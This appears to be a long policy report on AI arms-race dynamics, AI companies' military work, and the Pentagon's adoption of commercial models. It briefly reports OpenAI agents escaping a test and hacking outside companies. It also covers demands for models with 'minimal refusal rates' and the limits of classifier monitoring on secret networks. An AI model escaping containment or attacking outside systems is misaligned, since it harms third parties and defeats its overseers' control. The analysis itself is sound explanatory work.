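Gan calls this an illustrative scenario, and the results change a lot with the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months, the model can't account for companies choosing to spend 50%.

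The reasons for the difference in speed may be more reliable than the numbers. Each company considers only the third of the added danger that falls on itself, but gets all of the improvement in its chance of winning. If one company slows to the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut their spending only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, less than one might expect, because the companies respond by racing harder. For similar reasons, Gan doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to slow the companies down.

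### People and language models in a race game

Most of these models assume players who work out their best choice, although those in the model by Han and colleagues mostly imitate whoever is doing better. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability that depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

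Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The design of the game may explain part of this, because it makes a small cut in safety tempting at every level of risk. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10%, so that player expects about 99 points.

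The clearest pattern was that people copied each other. In an analysis of 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher after an opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and being behind had a barely significant effect in one version and no significant effect in another.

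In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) then had seven language models play the game. They compared 420 records of the models' play, 60 from each model, with 340 records from the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
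| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Some models were more cautious than people and others more reckless, so the experiment doesn't support a general claim about AI in either direction. People also varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort most of the records into eleven patterns of play. The humans showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

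GPT-5-nano's 17% is not evidence of caution, because a model can give a sensible-looking answer without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues' main test of understanding covered one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story told around the game. Under the same rules, it never chose Unsafe in some versions and did so about a third of the time in others. Five of the seven models in the comparison are small and cheap, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

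### Do these models fit armies?

When an ordinary weapon fails, it is mainly a problem for the army using it. A drone that loses its target wastes a flight, and an air-defence system that misidentifies aircraft may shoot down friendly ones. If only the state that deployed the AI suffered the loss D in Tan's model, the loss would no longer cancel out. In the example above, that state would wait to deploy until V reached 120 instead of deploying at 20.

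For many weapons, reliability is part of performance. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability in their model, but a drone that hits the target its operator chose is both safer and more useful. An army therefore has a strong reason to test its weapons, even when competition is fierce.

This reason is weaker when failures are rare, because testing is expensive and may not find them. An army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A government in a hurry could easily stop after 300 perfect trials and feel reassured, though these rule out only failure rates above about 1%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the army should expect about 100 failures in 100,000 uses.

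The Patriot missile system shows how harmful rare failures can be. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. These failures were rare, given that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, a figure later noted by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Patriot had been in service for nearly two decades, so haste to beat a rival is a poor explanation for these errors.

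An army also has less reason to prevent failures that mostly harm other people. If software mistakes a family's house for a command post, civilians die, and the army that trusted it may suffer little. If a warning system mistakes an exercise for an attack and starts a war, both countries suffer, but each has reason to count only its own losses when deciding how much to test. An accidental war like this is much closer to the shared disasters in the models.

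*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes accidental escalation of a crisis among the risks that states share when they deploy new technology. It finds that the danger depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

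A race between armies would probably do little harm to testing for common failures, such as drones that miss. It is more likely to weaken testing for rare failures, harm to civilians and accidental escalation.

### Evidence on military testing

This prediction is hard to check because armies seldom publish detailed test results for their AI. American testing rules are fairly strict on paper. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against enemies who adapt. A separate law requires operational testing before major weapons go into full production. But the directive covers only weapons, not software that just proposes targets, and many cheap drones and software updates are too small to count as major programmes under the law.

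American officials seem to want less testing, or at least quicker testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The January 2026 strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. Under that strategy, the Barrier Removal Board could waive the directive on autonomous weapons, because the directive isn't a statute. The Pentagon put a version of Gemini into use in four days. That was probably enough time to check an office assistant for obvious problems, but it wouldn't be enough to find rare failures in a system that helps choose targets.

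Hegseth's cut to the office that oversees testing is evidence of pressure on testing, but it doesn't show that American military AI has become less reliable. The office mostly oversees tests that the armed services run themselves, and the services may have kept testing as much as before. Hegseth also justified the cut partly as a way to save money, so competition with China may not have been the main reason. A comparison of test hours or failure rates for similar systems before and after a rival's advance would be better evidence.

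Even less is public about testing in China. The short deadlines in the Chinese military's requests to companies leave little time for thorough trials, but a short first contract doesn't rule out years of testing later.

In Ukraine, both armies do much of their testing in battle. If one drone in five loses its target, the crews will notice within a day and complain to the manufacturer. But a fault that makes a drone attack the wrong country once in 100,000 flights may go undetected until such an attack happens.

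## Why AI companies work with militaries, and why some hold back

Armies that want AI quickly depend on companies that have plenty of other customers. Some of these companies compete for military work, some have turned it down, and Google has done both. Their reasons affect how much power a government has over them. A company that mainly wants money will usually agree if the offer improves, while one that objects to how an army would use its model may still refuse.

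### Five motives

Executives tend to explain military work as a matter of principle, and they would probably do so whatever their reasons were. Their conduct is better evidence of those reasons, especially when acting on a principle costs them money.

| Motive | Conduct that would support it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Pursues contracts that are large compared with its sales | Large contracts also bring influence |
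| Government goodwill | Sells to the government at a loss, or for very little | It is building a market for later |
| Influence over how armies use its models | Asks for limits and gives up the contract if it can't get them | Limits protect its reputation |
| Belief that democracies should lead | Turns away paying customers linked to rival states | It wants to keep its methods from competitors |
| Fear that a competitor will take the contract | Loosens its rules soon after a rival bids or leaves | Both are responding to the same new demand |

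Some firms stay away because selling to the Pentagon is difficult. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms, interviewed some of them, and found that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but that its contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles. Firms wanted contracts that they could negotiate, win quickly and adjust as the work went on. Bowne finished the research in early 2023, before the makers of the largest language models sold much to the Pentagon, so the findings apply better to smaller firms.

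### What the contracts are worth

In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic's lasting two years. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic could lose its contract after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security.

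Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $200 million in a little over a day. The other amounts below come from March 2026 court filings, which Reuters summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

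| Anthropic's government business | Amount per year | Share of revenue at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | Up to $100 million | 0.15% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts it feared losing at once | Over $150 million | 0.2% |
| All public-sector customers, as expected for 2026 | Over $500 million | 0.7% |

The contract was larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. In August 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5 billion, so $100 million was 2% of it. Executives also projected that public-sector business would grow to several billion dollars within five years. Revenue is therefore a believable motive, but a weak one for a company that could earn the same amount elsewhere in days.

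A military's goodwill may be worth more to an AI company than its contracts. In court filings, Anthropic's finance chief put the revenue at risk from Pentagon work itself in the hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026, but the total at risk in the billions, mostly from other customers. One partner had already switched to a rival's model for a project at the US Food and Drug Administration, which lost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue, and over 100 business customers had written to the company in alarm. The executives were asking the court to block the designation, so they had reason to make the harm look large. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, that its revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter.

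The prices AI companies charged civilian agencies are the clearest sign that they want goodwill. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the federal government a year of their chatbots for $1, and Google then offered its own for 47 cents. Prices that low can't have been meant to earn revenue, at least not that year.

### Google leaves Project Maven and comes back

Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in 2017, and Google joined later that year to supply image-recognition software for the project's drone video. A Google executive told staff the work was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed colleagues hoping it would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

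Most Google employees learned of the project in early 2018. Thousands signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later it published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. But CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that Google would keep working with the military on things like search and rescue, and that Pichai did not explain who would enforce the pledge.

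In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won the contract anyway. In December 2022 Google accepted a share of the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion across four companies. It dropped its weapons pledge two years later, in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new principles by pointing to global competition and writing that democracies should lead in AI.

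After Google left Project Maven, Palantir and other contractors took over the work, and the Pentagon still got its software. Companies that fear losing a contract to a competitor can point to this case.

### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but still barred users from developing weapons or harming people. It cited cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as an example of permitted work. By December it had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, which suggests that a ban on developing weapons can be interpreted broadly.

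In November 2024 Meta let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, its family of open-weight models, although the ordinary licence forbids military use. Llama was free to download, so Meta wasn't doing this for the fees. Meta argued that the world should build on American open models rather than Chinese ones, which would also suit it commercially. It probably also wanted to look helpful to Washington, because Reuters had reported a few days earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Llama.

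Anthropic, which had no long-standing refusal of military work to reverse, agreed with Palantir and Amazon in November 2024 to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. In June 2025 it released versions of the model built for classified work. Anthropic also provides some of the best evidence for two of the less commercial motives. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive estimated the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, more than the Pentagon contract paid in a year. The policy also made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude, so Anthropic may not have acted from conviction alone.

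In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s reputation* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company later had to warn investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm". A company that cared only about revenue or goodwill would probably have agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

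OpenAI, Meta and Google all changed their policies within a 13-month period. Fear of competitors would explain the timing, but so would the fact that language models had only recently become useful enough for armies to want them. The events of 2026 are a better test of whether fear of competitors influences these decisions. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that Google and OpenAI were both negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

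### What employees can do

Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, described by TechRadar, urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions. Its title, "We Will Not Be Divided", responds to the fear that if one company refuses, the Pentagon will give the contract to a competitor. No company would lose business to another if they all refused. OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

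The 2018 protest did better, though only a small share of the staff signed. Even the usually cited 4,000 signatures would have been under 5% of the roughly 85,000 people then working for Google's parent company. It helped that the contract was tiny and that skilled AI researchers were hard to replace. By 2026 the government was willing to punish a supplier that refused its terms, and rivals were ready to step in.

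Employees may have more influence before they are hired than after. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible, and recruits could encourage limits on military work in the same way. They could also push companies towards defence work if enough good engineers prefer it.

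### Suppliers and the rival

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, Scale AI used a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell him that America must win "the AI war". Scale AI supplies labelled data to AI developers and to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive, told Albergotti (*Scale AI CEO to Trump*, 2025) that he was encouraged by a White House that wanted the industry's advice. In the accompanying letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, Wang wrote that America was in a "technological arms race" and that China's government was spending about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use.

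Wang's first recommendation was to spend more on data. He wrote that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into computing, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the US government put roughly 90% into algorithms. If the government spent $1 billion on AI this way, at most $100 million would go to data. If it instead spent ten times as much, as China supposedly did, and adopted the industry's proportions, $3 billion would go to data, at least thirty times as much, and Scale AI would have been well placed to win some of it.

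Wang gave no source in the letter for the tenfold figure. His warning was self-interested, but later tests, which put the gap at between three and eight months, support his claim that Chinese models were no longer more than a year behind. In April 2025, a House committee invited him to testify, and in *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2025) he again spoke of the steps needed to stay ahead of China.

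Other companies also cited competition with China, but each asked for a different policy that suited its own business. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones could not rely on fair use, the copyright rule that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic asked for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that such limits would only help its Chinese competitors. In July 2026 Anthropic warned again about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation (quoted in Willison, 2026).

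That doesn't prove any of them insincere. Amodei, for example, also warns about his own industry. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios, he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, then named AI companies themselves as the next source of risk.

Suppliers' warnings would feed an arms race only if they changed what a government buys and the rival responded to those purchases. The first condition is hard to check, because American officials were talking about competition with China years before Scale AI's advertisement, and nobody can say what the 2027 budget would have looked like without the lobbying. People have made similar accusations against arms makers for more than a century, and two of those cases are much better documented.

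### The Mulliner affair

Herbert Mulliner managed Coventry Ordnance Works, a British company that had invested heavily in making large naval guns and was short of orders. From 1906 he told the Admiralty that Krupp, the German arms maker, was expanding its capacity to build guns and mountings for battleships. He repeated this to the Cabinet in March 1909. That month ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the newest type of big-gun warship, by the spring of 1912. Newspapers and the opposition demanded eight new British ships, and the government ordered all eight. In the spring of 1912, Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service.

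Mulliner lost his job later in 1909. He then described his warnings in letters to The Times and complained that the government had ignored him for three years. Critics of the arms trade took the letters as a confession that a salesman had invented the scare.

The affair showed that a supplier who stood to gain a lot had taken an alarming claim to ministers, that they listened to him, and that the forecast they gave Parliament was far too high. It did not show that he caused the scare. His warnings had achieved very little before 1909, and by then the Admiralty had its own reports, including some from its naval attaché in Berlin. Those reports had some basis, because the German navy had promised contracts for two ships before the German parliament approved the money. The forecast was wrong mainly because ministers assumed Germany would build as many ships as it could. It is also unclear whether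 Britain's eight ships made Germany build more, because a German law of 1908 had already fixed how many it would start each year.

### The Nye Committee

From 1934 to 1936 a US Senate committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota investigated the arms industry. It could demand private company papers, and it heard more than 200 witnesses. It found that arms makers had bribed foreign officials, that shipbuilders had colluded on bids for navy contracts, and that companies had lobbied against limits on selling arms. It never proved that arms makers and bankers had dragged the country into the First World War, as many Americans had hoped or feared it would. In its report, the committee accepted that the evidence did not show that arms makers were the only cause of any war, but it considered it dangerous to leave them free to frighten governments into arming.

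The committee lost its funding in early 1936, after Nye accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of misleading Congress about secret wartime treaties. By then Congress had begun to pass laws against selling arms to countries at war, which later made it harder to help Britain and France against Germany. Even with access to private letters, the senators could show only that companies wanted governments to buy more, not how much influence the companies had. People who study AI companies have mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to publish, so they should expect to prove less.

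### Calls for a slower pace

Some AI suppliers and their employees want governments to help make it possible to slow AI development, which counts against the theory that suppliers simply profit from haste. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) makes clear that they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being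 Able to Pace the Frontier*.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

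In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree to limit the speed of progress, and those governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to help develop a better one.

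A six-week delay matters if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, because it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. It was also longer than some readers of Anthropic's prospectus had expected. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did, because its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI.

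### Do the proposals protect the leaders?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that keep competitors out (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI*, 2026). In September, Sacks had told the companies to slow down if they were worried and to ask for nothing in return. He thought product liability, the threat of being sued for harm, should keep them careful (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), also criticizes Amodei, but he wants regulation. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he doesn't think AI companies should regulate themselves.

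Rules can favour large companies. If an outside audit cost $20 million, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. The effect would be smaller if the law covered only companies that train frontier models, since they already spend enormous sums. Amodei also proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next. This would slow the leader and a close follower equally, so the gap between them would stay about the same. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, by contrast, binds only Anthropic, and only when it is in the lead.

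Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants states to be free to go further than Congress in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the new rules to protect companies from liability.

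Mowshowitz instead objects that Anthropic pushes its competitors to go faster by staying at the front to set an example. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that a leading company has more power to improve the others' behaviour, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

None of these proposals would slow the military's use of existing models. Amodei supports safety talks with China but also wants to keep restricting China's chip supply, and he promised in September that companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An official in Beijing could easily read that as a plan for the United States to win the race while taking more care over safety.

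## How commercial AI models reach the US military

A company that agrees to work with the Pentagon still has to get its model onto military computers. The two sides negotiate a contract, engineers adapt the model, a cloud company hosts it, security officials approve it, and an integrator connects it to the software that staff already use. When the company releases a better version, some of this work starts again.

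### The July 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a program carries out a series of steps by itself. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The office didn't specify which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, Newsroom America reported.

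A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and actual payments can be much smaller. OpenAI's award became public a month before the others. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025) reported that it came with $2 million up front, or 1% of the ceiling.

At least two of the four awards, those to OpenAI and Anthropic, are "other transaction" agreements. These are exempt from the rules for ordinary government purchases, so the two sides can negotiate their own terms and change the work as they go. Bowne recommended using them to attract commercial AI firms. One drawback for outsiders is that the government doesn't have to list them on its public spending website, as Poulson notes.

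The news site The Intercept sued to get the contracts. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions. These prototypes became the basis for the tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

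The contracts also cover the exchange of information and advice. The companies may receive test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they tell the Pentagon how well their models perform and what they expect future ones to do, comment on its AI strategy, and join it in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through simulated crises. Google also agreed to give briefings on how America's adversaries use AI. A supplier that sees the customer's plans early and helps shape them has a clear advantage over a newcomer.

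The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies, since nobody else knows as much about their unreleased models. But it also needs other sources, and Hegseth's cut to its testing office makes the companies' claims harder to check.

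### Engineers inside the military

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed an amended contract that allows the Pentagon to use its models on classified networks. Under the contract, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military to help government staff set up and use the system. These engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region such as the Middle East. xAI also offered "forward-deployed" support under its 2025 contract, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.

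Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers are "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The released pages support the claim that engineers work closely with the Pentagon. They are weaker evidence that this work is on surveillance, targeting and killing, because the government blacked out much of what would show which systems are involved. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract. The released documents on Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may have one.

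### "Minimal refusal rates"

AI companies train their public models to refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. Many of these refusals hinder military work, so adapting a model for an army usually means making it refuse less.

Some refusals are worth keeping, and a target for the refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Suppose analysts make 1,000 requests in a week and the public version of the model refuses 100 of them. Ninety of those are ordinary military work, such as estimating the range of an enemy missile, and ten are things no army should ask for, such as files on peaceful American protesters. If the supplier retrains the model until it refuses only five requests, it will fulfill at least 85 of the ordinary requests, but also at least five of the bad ones.

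One of the documents released in the lawsuit is a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that it requires OpenAI to deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". P00003 expands the July 2025 deal, and a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

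OpenAI's spokesman said that the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the final agreement doesn't include it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it was in an earlier one.

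The Pentagon evidently wanted a model that would seldom refuse. Whether OpenAI agreed to supply one is unproven. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft, but officials do send out the wrong file sometimes. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, and publishing its text would probably settle the matter, but the government has blacked it out. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses.)

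### Adaptation and hosting

Suppliers can also adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Anthropic planned to work with Pentagon teams to tune its models on the department's own data, according to TechRepublic. Classified data makes this much harder. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on it (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Partly for this reason, the Pentagon was asking Congress in September to pay for government-owned data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

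The finished model then needs computers to run on. Google offers "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet, and the government has cleared them for Secret and Top Secret work. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it will provide its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and won't install them on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field, such as those on drones.

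This arrangement lets OpenAI keep some control after the sale. It runs its own safety software alongside the model, including classifiers, smaller programs that check for forbidden uses and that OpenAI can update. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that the military keeps to the agreed limits. That is possible in principle, but the checks happen on a secret network, so only staff with security clearances can look into anything a classifier flags. OpenAI says it will have such people "in the loop", but doesn't say how many or how much of the military's use they will see.

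### Security approval

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers anything up to Secret. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had reached level 5 by 31 August 2026, when they joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial chatbots (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

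OpenAI had announced the plan on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), so staff waited 203 days. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes at least part of the wait to months of security testing. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and officials have boasted of integrating a new Gemini model in four days. Gemini was probably faster because it was already on the site and only the model was new, whereas ChatGPT needed approval as a whole new service. If so, the Pentagon takes much longer to add a supplier than to update an existing supplier's model.

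The 203-day wait lasted nearly seven months, about as long as the larger estimates of China's lag behind the United States. But the version of ChatGPT that staff received in August may have been newer than the one OpenAI had in February, so we can't infer the model's age from the wait.

Security approval mainly covers data protection and doesn't show that a model's answers are right. After the July 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models, and did not get a full answer. Khlaaf said at the time, in comments republished by the AI Now Institute, that such testing normally takes much longer than these contracts allowed. However, CDAO was buying prototypes and could have tested them later.

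### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Mazol said only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and they relied on "homebrew" models from places like the Air Force's research laboratory. By 22 September 2026, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

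Two days later, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The site can't have had more users in one week than it has ever had, so at least one official was probably using an old figure or a different definition of a user. Either way, more than half of the people with access have tried it. Mazol's half a million, about one in six of those with access, is a better guide to how many have changed the way they work.

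US military staff use ChatGPT mostly for office work. The version on the site is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. Mazol said that frontier models would also spread to the Secret and Top Secret networks.

Officials who use GenAI.mil disagree about how good it is. One told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff must run a document through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Another pays for Claude at home and finishes in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government computers. This official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or use it inside an email inbox. Both spoke anonymously, and the times are the second official's own estimates. The complaint about agents is odd, since a senior official said in the spring that staff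 had already created 100,000 of them. Perhaps some users have tools that others lack, or the official count uses "agent" to mean something quite simple.

Computing power is the other limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him because "we don't have the capacity". He wants staff to use models no larger than a task requires, which would mean using the newest frontier model less often.

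### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System is used much closer to the fighting. It combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data, and helps staff find and choose targets. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the Iran campaign began. Since 1 October, Marine Corps units have had to give every authorised member an account. The Pentagon's contract with Palantir allows nearly $1.3 billion of spending through 2029, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

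A language model is only one part of Maven. CDAO said in 2025 that many staff would get commercial models through systems they already used, such as Maven. A user may therefore not know which company's model wrote a summary or notice when the model changes.

Maven is also replacing older software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it had taken the place of "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a "program of record" by the end of September. That status normally gives a programme a regular place in the budget and makes it harder to cancel.

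### Commercial models in operations

Named officials have confirmed that Maven was important in the war with Iran, and that it used commercial language models during 2026. They have said very little about what the models did. Stanley credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Some of that help came from image recognition, and some from having all the data in one place.

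| Claim about 2026 | Who makes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley, on the record | How much language models contributed |
| Maven moved from Claude to other companies' models | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, on the record | Which tasks each model did |
| Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran | The Wall Street Journal, as retold by The Intercept | Whether officers struck the targets it identified |
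| Claude at home is twelve times as fast as government systems | One anonymous official | Whether others find the same |

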